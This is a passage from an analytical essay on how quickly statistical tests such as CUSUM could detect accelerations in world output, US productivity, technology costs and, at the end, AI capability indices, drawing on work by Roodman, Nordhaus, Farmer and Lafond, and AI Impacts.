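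The early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. With Roodman's figure of 168 million, population grew 0.037% a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the true figure was 50% higher, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within the 75% range.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepted that the data from 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but still preferred a smooth curve. Growth has kept rising since 1500, when the data are better, and three exponentials fit that period terribly. A model with several separate jumps also has more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any B above 0 leads to infinity. But he was open to the idea that growth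 accelerates in episodes, because the 1820 figure was so far from the model's prediction.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That is fair for the period since 1500. For earlier periods, the figures are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few steps, and more sophisticated statistics can't fix that. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses De Long's data. Early incomes in that data are estimated from population growth, and the population figures come from Kremer, so the finding adds little independent support.

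The choice of model determines which changes should surprise an observer. The Industrial Revolution is an obvious break from steady growth, but most of it continues a hyperbolic trend, so under that model only the growth above the trend counts as evidence of a break.

### Has output ever doubled too suddenly?

Christiano's rule requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and it can be used to look for sudden accelerations without fitting a curve. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts asked whether output had ever broken the same pattern on a longer timescale, by doubling in n years without having already doubled in 4n years.

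It found two apparent cases, both long before written statistics. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Records from before 10,000 BC are very sparse, but they suggest that output was growing at a pace that would have doubled it in around 45,000 years.

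Only the doubling from 4000 to 3000 BC also appears in Roodman's series, where output grows by a factor of 2.06. From 10,000 to 4000 BC, output grows by a factor of 1.8, just short of a doubling. Both results depend mainly on population estimates, which could be wrong by a factor of two at these dates. The finding is therefore suggestive at best, although farming plausibly changed growth more abruptly than anything since.

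The Industrial Revolution, the best-documented acceleration in history, fits the pattern and was slow by Christiano's rule. Output doubled in about 33 years after 1870, but it had already more than doubled in the 132 years before that.

The rule would also have been slow. Someone living in 4000 BC would have had to wait until about 3000 BC for the doubling to finish. CUSUM would be no faster, even with perfect annual records. Its average delay is about 2,000 years if growth rises from 0.005% to 0.06% a year, the noise is 1.5 percentage points, as in modern world output, and the observer allows one false alarm in 10,000 years.

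### When did the Industrial Revolution become visible?

Britain has much better records than the world as a whole, yet historians still disagree about when its growth began. The traditional view is that it started around 1800. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution downwards. This implied that output per person in the mid-eighteenth century was higher than historians had thought, so substantial growth must have happened earlier. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later estimated that income per person had been rising slowly since 1270. Revisions like these leave a smaller rise in growth to detect, so detecting it takes longer.

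Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start of productivity growth, using wages and population in England from 1250 to 1860. Their simplest equation is

log wage = constant − α × log population + log productivity.

With a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back where they had been in 1300. Productivity therefore can't have changed much over that period. During the seventeenth century, wages and population started to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

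Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity didn't grow at all before 1600, then grew 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The start in 1600 has been stable across versions of the paper, but the later acceleration has moved:

| Version | Earlier growth per decade | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% from 1600 to 1810 | "Rapid acceleration" |
| 2023 | 3% from 1600 to 1760 | 6% per decade from 1770 |
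| 2025 | 2% from 1600 to 1800 | 5% per decade from 1810 |

The first row comes from the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), and the second from the March 2023 draft. The same three economists, studying the same country two centuries later, moved their date for the break by 40 years and then moved it back.

The size of the break depends on the model too. Steam power made land less important because producing energy no longer required so much of it. If the model ignores this, the estimated jump in productivity in 1810 becomes much larger. An older series by Gregory Clark shows no overall productivity gain between the fifteenth century and the mid-nineteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find a 95% rise between 1500 and 1850. Their estimate seems more believable, partly because it uses wages and population, which are among the best-measured series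 for the period. Robert Allen's figures for farming also show a large gain.

Better data would have solved only part of the problem. Suppose that an observer had accurate figures for world output every year, with growth rates equal to the averages in Roodman's series. Real accelerations are centuries apart, so the observer allows only one false alarm in a thousand years. The CUSUM formulas then give these average delays:

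| Rise in world growth | Noise of 0.75 points | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700: 0.19% to 0.52% | 37 years | 96 years | 217 years |
| 1820: 0.52% to 0.84% | 39 years | 102 years | 226 years |
| 1870: 0.84% to 2.1% | 4 years | 14 years | 40 years |

Nobody knows how much world output varied from year to year before 1800. Harvests, wars and epidemics must have made individual countries very volatile, though some of this would have averaged out across the world. With noise of 1.5 points, the observer would detect the rise of 1700 in about 1796. The rise of 1820 would take a century to detect on its own, but growth jumped again after 50 years, and the observer would usually detect this larger jump first. The observer would detect the rise of 1870 by the mid-1880s.

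These figures understate how long the early changes would take to detect. If 30% of each year's deviation from average growth carries over to the next year, the delay for 1700 increases from 96 years to about 140. The table also assumes that the observer knows the old growth rate exactly. A single test of average growth would need 123 years to detect the rise of 1700 with a known baseline, but about 320 years if the observer had to estimate the baseline from the previous two centuries. The changes are dated to 1700, 1820 and 1870 because Maddison made estimates for those years, but growth probably rose gradually, which would take longer to detect.

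The economy was growing so slowly that, even at the new growth rate, output would have risen by only about 65% in the 96 years before the alarm. The delay is much shorter for the 1870 change, and output would have risen by about a third. An observer would usually have learned of either change before output had doubled.

English productivity would have been even harder to use. Its annual growth rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points in 1600, and with noise of 1.5 points, the test would take about 180 years on average to detect the change. The alarm would have come around 1780, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way.

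A narrower series could have allowed earlier detection. In France, which Roodman uses to represent the world's leading economies, income per person grew 0.05% a year from 1700 to 1820 and 1.0% a year from 1820 to 1870. Even with noise of 3 percentage points, CUSUM would detect that change in about 60 years, compared with 226 years for the 1820 change in world output growth.

Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the new, faster rate. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and about every 15 years afterwards, while world output took roughly a century to double. With noise of 3 points, CUSUM would need only about 16 years to detect the change in journal growth. But an observer in 1750 would have had to know that journals were worth counting, and many other things must have grown quickly for a while without transforming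 the economy.

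## Trying the test on modern GDP and productivity

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% a year until 1995, and by about 3% a year again for the next decade. These two shifts are small compared with a takeoff, but the records are far better than those for the Industrial Revolution. Economists broadly agree on when each shift began, and the estimates they made at the time survive, along with the data available to them.

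### How long economists took to notice

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, regularly publishes an estimate of the long-run trend in productivity growth. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects these estimates. The CEA put the trend at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. If the slowdown began in 1973, the CEA took about four years to make half the correction and nearly six to make all of it.

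The speed-up of the 1990s took about as long to recognise. The CEA's estimate stayed at 1.2% or 1.3% in every report from 1995 to 1999, then rose to 2.0% in January 2000 and 2.3% a year later. Estimates from the Congressional Budget Office and a survey of professional forecasters followed almost the same path. The speed-up is usually dated to around the start of 1996, so the delay was about four years.

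Edge and colleagues note that productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the shifts themselves, so its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. The CUSUM formulas give an average delay of 4.1 years in detecting a rise from 1.3% to 2.9%, with one false alarm every 40 years. The economists therefore took about as long as one would expect given the noise.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, a form of *Kalman filter*, reproduces the economists' estimates well:

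new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

They set λ at 0.115, so a year in which growth is one percentage point above the estimate raises the estimate by about a tenth of a point. Even if growth moved to a new rate and stayed exactly there, this rule would take between five and six years to close half the gap. With λ at 0.22 it would take less than three years, but the estimates would be erratic. On the figures available at the time, they would have fallen to 0.8% in 1997 and risen to 3.2% by 2004.

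### Revisions to the figures

Economists in the late 1990s also had misleading data. In January 1997, published figures showed productivity growing 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. The table shows how some of the figures later changed. Each initial figure includes a stand-in for fourth-quarter data, which the government had not yet published.

| Year | First figure | As of January 1999 | As of January 2001 | As of January 2004 |
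|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | – | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | – | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The first figure and the one from 2004 differ by 0.8 points on average, about half the size of the shift that economists were trying to detect. Growth in 1996 turned out much faster than first reported, and growth in 2000 much slower.

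Some of the changes came from new methods. In late 1999, the government changed how it measures output, which added 0.4 points to annual GDP growth for 1987–1994 and 0.2 points for 1995–1998. Because the revision raised growth more in the earlier years, it made the acceleration slightly smaller. But an observer who compared the new figures with a baseline copied from an old report would have mistaken the effect of the new method for faster growth. A fixed baseline should therefore always cover the same years but use the latest figures for them.

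A CUSUM on these data shows how the revisions can affect an alarm. The test assumes an old average of 1.3%, a new average of 2.9% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A threshold of 2.1 gives about one false alarm every 40 years. Each January, the observer recalculates the running total W from 1990 onward, using the figures then available.

| January of | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
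|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The alarm goes off in January 2001, five years after the speed-up began and a year after the CEA changed its mind. With the data available a year later, it no longer goes off, because the government had cut its figure for 2000 growth from 4.4% to 3.3% and growth in 2001 was weak. It goes off again in January 2003. A rule for real-time data therefore has to specify whether a revision can cancel an alarm. This example also slightly overstates how well CUSUM would have done, because nobody in 1996 knew that the new average would be 2.9%.

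### What break tests find in hindsight

Decades of later data make the two shifts easier to see, but the statistical evidence is still mixed. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break at an unknown date in data up to 2003. If growth had been steady, a result as strong as theirs would have occurred about 10% of the time for nonfarm businesses and about 1% of the time with farms included. At a 5% threshold, the test therefore finds a break only when farms are included.

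Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, ran three stability tests on US output per hour, and only one found a change. The Bai–Perron method did find at least one break, and its best two dates were around 1973 and between 1996 and 1997. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) uses quarterly data from 1947 to 2018 and dates the slowdown to the first quarter of 1973.

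The best-known study of the question, Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001), applied the new methods to data on factories that make durable goods, such as cars and machinery. According to Jimeno and colleagues, Hansen found strong evidence of both breaks. However, strucchange's *US Labor Productivity*, a worked example from a statistics package, gets different results from the same series. There the best single break is in December 1981, and the best pair is in July 1965 and April 1991. A model with no breaks does slightly better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra break. The series is very noisy because it is monthly and covers only one part of the economy, and a researcher can find different breaks, or none, by changing the method.

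The same example includes a monitoring test of the kind that Chu and colleagues developed. It fits a model to data from 1964–1979 and checks every month from January 1980. The alarm goes off in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with another. If the speed-up began in early 1996, the delays are about two and a half and four and a half years. The test used figures as they stood in 2001, so an observer at the time might have waited longer.

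### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich (2003) concluded that productivity data alone don't provide enough evidence of a change in trend, so they added data on hourly pay and consumption. In the long run, both should grow in line with productivity, because all three depend on technical progress. Short-term noise affects each series differently, so a movement in all three is more likely to be a change in trend.

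*Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, by Kahn and Rich, describes a model that assumes trend growth is always either 2.9% or 1.3%. The model uses hours worked to separate the business cycle from the trend. It doesn't need a date for the change, and it gives the probability that trend growth is at the higher rate. Kahn and Rich ran it on the figures available each August. The probability rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the one calculated in 2006 with seven more years of data.

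Kahn and Rich describe this as detection within two years, because their model dates the speed-up to 1997. Measured from early 1996, the delay is two and a half to three and a half years, which is still shorter than the CEA's. But they built the model after the speed-up, when they already knew that growth had two typical rates and that pay and consumption had risen along with productivity. Using real-time data can't remove that hindsight. They also tried adding share prices, which might be expected to react first, but found them too volatile to help.

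In the third quarter of 2005, the model began to signal a return to slow growth because pay was rising more slowly. The government then revised the pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 the estimated probability of the slow state was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the warning a "false alarm", but it was probably correct, and it came about a year after the slowdown began. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), productivity in the business sector grew 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015.

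### Countries that suddenly grew faster

The United States provides only a few cases, while the world's other economies provide many. In 2005, the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik published a widely used filter for finding growth accelerations in national records. A year counts as the start of an acceleration if income per person meets three conditions:

- it grows at least 3.5% a year over the next seven years;
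- this is at least two percentage points faster than in the previous seven years;
- it ends the period above its earlier peak.

The last condition excludes countries that are only recovering from a war or a slump. The filter found more than 80 accelerations since the 1950s.

The filter needs seven more years of data to confirm a starting year. An observer who reruns it every year may detect an acceleration sooner but misdate it. For example, if growth shifts from 3% to 6%, the seven-year average passes 5% after five years of faster growth, and the filter dates the start two years too early. Applied to productivity, the filter would also have missed the American speed-up of the 1990s, because growth rose by only 1.5 points and didn't reach 3.5%.

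The filter can also give false alarms. Suppose a country's income grows 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and this average never changes. If growth is measured as a simple seven-year average, the first two conditions hold by chance in about 9% of years. Qualifying years tend to cluster, so there are fewer false episodes than qualifying years, but a search through a hundred countries would still find many. A stricter threshold makes sense for world output, which is much less volatile than the output of a typical developing country.

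Waiting seven or eight years does help, because many accelerations fade. Aizenman and Spiegel's *Takeoffs* (2007) examined 241 periods of stagnation in 146 countries. About 130 of them (54%) ended in a takeoff, which the paper defines as a sustained period of high growth after stagnation. Only about 60 of those takeoffs (46%) lasted eight years or longer, so someone who declared a lasting change as soon as growth picked up would have been wrong more often than right.

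### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Growth is a late signal, so an economic indicator that changes earlier would help. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) derives several candidates from a model of growth. The paper defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In the model, firms produce output with labour and with "information capital", such as computers and software, which keeps improving. If s is capital's share of national income, then

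growth of output = s × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour.

Rapid improvement in computers therefore has little effect on growth while s is small. Whether s rises depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If the price of capital falls by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 1.25% more capital relative to labour, the elasticity is 1.25. When the elasticity is above 1, the extra quantity outweighs the lower price, so capital's share keeps rising. The economy comes to depend almost entirely on capital, which produces more capital, and growth accelerates without limit. When the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and faster computers eventually stop affecting growth.

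In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in US data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Business outside farming, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | None |
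| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio has slowly fallen | None |
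| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, thanks to software and research | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden progress in computing shows up in other industries | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative: no general acceleration | None |

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards products that are quickly becoming cheaper, which could speed up growth even without a singularity. Data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929 suggest that products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

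The first test matters most in theory but is the least informative in practice. Other researchers' estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology improves labour and capital equally, but 0.66 if the model allows for a steady bias towards one of them. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, so we can't tell whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

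The sixth test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If statisticians underestimated the improvement in airlines' computers, for example, airlines would seem to produce more and more flights from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would rise sharply. Nordhaus found no such rise outside the computer industry.

That test would miss improvements that go straight to consumers, such as better phones. Nordhaus argues that these are too small to matter, but his calculation contains a slip. Consumer purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would underestimate total productivity growth by 0.25 points a year, not the 0.025 points given in the 2017 version. That is well below the 1.9-point slowdown after 2004, but not negligible.

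The dates in the table deserve little confidence. The estimate of 2100 assumes that capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, as it did after 2000, from a starting point of about 40%. If it rises by 0.2 points a year, its average pace since 1990, it will not reach 80% until about 2215. A straight-line projection also conflicts with the model, in which the process speeds up. Nordhaus acknowledges that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors.

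### Would past data show a future change?

An obvious objection to all six tests is that figures for 1948–2015 can't show whether AI will someday do work that no earlier machine could do. The elasticity of substitution estimated from those figures describes the machines of the time, and a better kind of machine could raise it. If that happened, past figures would be a poor guide to the singularity's date, even if they were accurate.

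Nordhaus's best reply is that the tests can be repeated to track changes over time. He expects that if machines begin to displace labour's share of income, the economy "will flash warning signals" while there is time to respond. On this view, a negative result means only that the process has not visibly started.

How much time the signals would give depends on the elasticity. In the model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

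(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where σ is now the elasticity and effective capital counts improvements in quality. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, this ratio must rise sixfold. With an elasticity of 1.25, that takes almost 8,000 times as much effective capital per worker. With an elasticity of 2, it takes only 36 times as much. If effective capital per worker doubled every year, as the computing power that a dollar buys roughly did between 1940 and 2014, the second case would take just over five years.

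Even then, capital's share would jump from 40% to 49% in the first year, which economists would easily notice. So the reply holds within the model, because a fast change gives less warning time but is much easier to detect. The reply fails if AI becomes powerful before firms use it widely, as Kokotajlo fears, because income shares would not move until afterwards.

### Looking for AI in recent figures

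The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker updates much of Nordhaus's scoreboard. Its two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research, continue old trends and match the only two of Nordhaus's tests that were positive. Its readings for output growth and productivity are not strong. The pattern has changed little since Nordhaus's tests, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI.

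Break tests on more specialised data also show no clear sign of AI. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) tests whether investment in information technology still rises and falls with US GDP. The correlation dropped from 0.45 to −0.12, but the break came in mid-2014, well before the paper's "AI era", which begins in 2021. A similar test on semiconductor production finds a break in mid-2020, which the pandemic could explain. The test on the electricity use of Irish data centres peaks at the start of 2021, as the paper predicted, but the peak value of 2.68 is far below the threshold for a search over dates, and the series has only 39 observations. None of these correlations measures productivity, so even a clear break in 2021 would have been weak evidence that AI had raised it.

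It is also too early for most effects to show. Suppose that AI began to raise US productivity growth at the start of 2025, and that an economist compares the average for 2025 and 2026 with a known earlier average. With noise of 1.5 points and a 5% false alarm rate, the chances of detecting the change are:

| Rise in productivity growth | Power after two years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12% |
| 1 point | 24% |
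| 2 points | 60% |
| 3 points | 88% |

A one-point rise in growth would matter as much as most of the 1990s speed-up, yet the economist would miss it three times out of four. Two years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against a three-point rise, but revisions could still change the first figures for 2026 by more than a point.

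## Trying the test on technology performance data

The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for decades, and many other technologies have become cheaper by 5% or 10% a year. Trends this steep are easier to monitor than GDP only if the noise in them isn't just as large.

### How noisy technological progress is

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They describe each one with the equation

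log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise,

where μ is the average yearly change and the noise has standard deviation K. This is a *random walk with drift*. A lucky year lowers the cost permanently, and the next year's change starts from the new level. In a second version, part of each shock arrives a year late:

noise this year = new shock + θ × last year's shock.

Because shocks accumulate, the delay formulas for GDP growth apply here, not the faster one for a capability index.

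To check the model, Farmer and Lafond put themselves at each past date in turn, estimated μ from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past changes, is

K² × (τ + τ² / m).

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from the error in μ, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30 with a five-year record but only 13 with a 33-year record. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, and a θ of 0.63 matched them well.

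Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. On average, the noise K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. A technology that improves by 10% a year therefore has noise of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the trend. For world output, the noise is about half the trend.

### Detecting a doubled rate of improvement

Take solar modules, with a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. If the rate doubles, μ moves to −0.20, and costs fall by 18% a year instead of almost 10%. The shift is two-thirds of the noise, exactly as for a one-point rise in world growth, so CUSUM again needs 10 years on average with one false alarm a century. A θ of 0.63 multiplies the variance that matters by (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²), or 1.9, and the delay becomes 15 years. The same calculation for other technologies gives:

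| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise (K) | Delay, independent shocks | Delay, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 4.8 years | 7.5 years |
| Typical technology | 0.10 | 0.096 | 5.7 years | 8.9 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10 years | 15 years |

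For a doubling of world growth from 3% to 6%, the detection delays were 2.2 and 3.5 years. Among the technologies, only transistors have slightly shorter delays. The delays matter more for technology because so much changes before the acceleration is detected. After ten years at the doubled rate, solar modules would cost about a third of what the old trend predicted.

These delays assume that the observer knows the old rate. For a single test at a known date, the formula for forecast errors gives the same correction for a short record as in the GDP case. Detecting a doubled rate for solar modules takes 14 years if the old rate is known and 24 years with the 33 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond had. With only five changes, the doubling can never be detected. If shocks are correlated, having only 33 changes lengthens the delay to more than a century. A doubled rate is much easier to detect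 for transistors, where a five-year record lengthens the delay only from 1.4 to 2.0 years if shocks are independent.

The old rate is usually stable enough to be worth estimating. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 years, by about as much as expected if each technology's rate is constant.

Using production figures instead of dates would probably not help much. Wright's law predicts that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast based on time is wrong, one based on Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

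### Has information technology accelerated all along?

A constant rate may be a good description for a few decades but not for a century. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures: data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and what each of them costs. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. They fitted the curve

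performance = (1 + λ × (α + β × t))^(1/λ),

which becomes exponential as λ approaches zero. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With a λ of −0.1, for example, a doubling time of three years would reach zero after 43 years.

The estimate of λ was significantly below zero for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth. But two exponentials joined at a kink also beat a single one in all six cases, and scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five. The dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful. These data therefore don't show whether information technology sped up once or has been speeding up continuously, although the two histories imply very different baselines for the next few decades.

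The rejection of steady growth may also be less secure than it looks. Nagy and colleagues let errors persist for years but assumed that they eventually fade. If shocks never fade, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, a series with a constant average growth rate can bend upwards by chance. Six series bending the same way is still decent evidence against steady growth, but weaker than if they were unrelated, because storage, bandwidth and computing draw on some of the same advances.

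*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) says instead that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates in the long run. Farmer and Lafond suggest, as a compromise, that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

Extrapolating the acceleration would have been a mistake for several computer components. Rieber reports in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and that memory per dollar grew more slowly than before. Hard drives became more expensive for a while after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011. But computations per dollar stayed on their exponential trend because chipmakers put several processors on each chip. A test using only clock speed would therefore have detected a slowdown that users hardly noticed.

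### The cost of computing since 1850

The clearest acceleration in these data is in the cost of computation. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006, and found that the cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of seven trillion. A Chow test put the break in the trend at 1944, although it couldn't rule out neighbouring years. A regression with a possible kink every ten years gives these rates:

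| Period | Yearly fall in log cost |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 |

The first break is easy to see in hindsight without a sophisticated test, but someone watching at the time would have had to wait to detect it. Farmer and Lafond's relationship implies a K of about 0.36 for a technology that improves this quickly. With that much noise throughout, CUSUM would have taken between four and a half and seven years to raise an alarm, which would have come around 1950. Even that estimate is optimistic, because very few electronic computers existed in the 1940s, and Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 may contain large errors.

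The speed-up of 1985 shows how much the baseline matters. Costs then fell 3.4 times as fast as in the previous decade, but only 1.6 times as fast as in 1945–1955. A rule that requires the pace to double would raise an alarm only if the baseline were the previous decade.

Both breaks also came close to a change in how Nordhaus measured performance. The index uses addition speed until about 1944, then instructions per second and similar formulas, and standard test programs from 1984. These changes could create a false break, but other evidence suggests that both breaks are real. From 1900 to 1978, the index grew at nearly the same rate as addition speed alone. Growth in processors' cycle speed also rose from 4% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s to 30% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s.

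Another weakness of price data is that prices include profits. Semiconductor prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) found that these shifts were statistically significant but partly reflected changes in the gap between price and cost. The faster fall in costs in the mid-1990s probably came from faster technical progress. The cost of computing is still falling rapidly, but less so since the mid-2010s, according to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023).

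### Does a jump mean faster progress?

Technologies sometimes improve sharply in a single step, and an observer then has to judge whether the faster pace will last. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such jumps in 38 trends and measured each by how many years early the new level arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

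AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were a century or more, but only 14 of the 39 departed clearly from a well-defined earlier trend. Ten events caused those 14, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb, which caused a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be rarer in technology generally. Neither of its two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump.

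The size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing closer to hyperbolically, and against that curve the jump is 11 to 13 years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that jumps and changes of pace tend to occur together. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Some of the changes were enormous:

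| Record or quantity | Event | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed | First jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

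Part of the link follows from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. If airspeed records begin to rise by 129 mph a year instead of 16, three years at the new pace add as much speed as 24 years at the old one. A record set three years after the last would then count as a jump of 21 years, even if only the pace had changed. The measured jump for the Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years.

Other jumps were followed by long periods without a new record. On many measures, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. Egypt's builders broke the height record five times in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. Some jumps came from steady progress that the record didn't show. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

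Grace counted how many changes of pace came with a jump, so the figures don't directly show how likely a given jump is to mark the start of a faster trend. They imply that at least 14 of the 88 jumps, or 16%, coincided with a sharp change of pace. Counted by trend, the share is 14 of the 20 that contained a jump, or 70%. The true figure for a single jump is probably between these, but Grace calls the observation a quick one that needs checking, and it doesn't separate speed-ups from slowdowns.

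This range greatly affects how long an observer should wait after a jump. Suppose a typical technology with independent shocks has a jump, its rate of improvement has in fact doubled, and the observer wants to be 90% sure. The observer needs about two and a half more years of data if the starting probability is 70%, and about seven if it is 16%. The new data should exclude the jump itself, because the starting probability already accounts for it.

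## Trying the test on AI capability indices

The formula for a change of slope suggests that an observer could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within about four months, much sooner than a similar change in GDP or in the cost of solar modules. AI progress sped up in 2024, which provides a real case to compare with the estimate.

### How the index links different tests

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones get nearly everything right. No single test covers the whole period, so the ECI links many tests. It uses the earlier formula for how a model's score depends on its capability and on the test's difficulty and sharpness.

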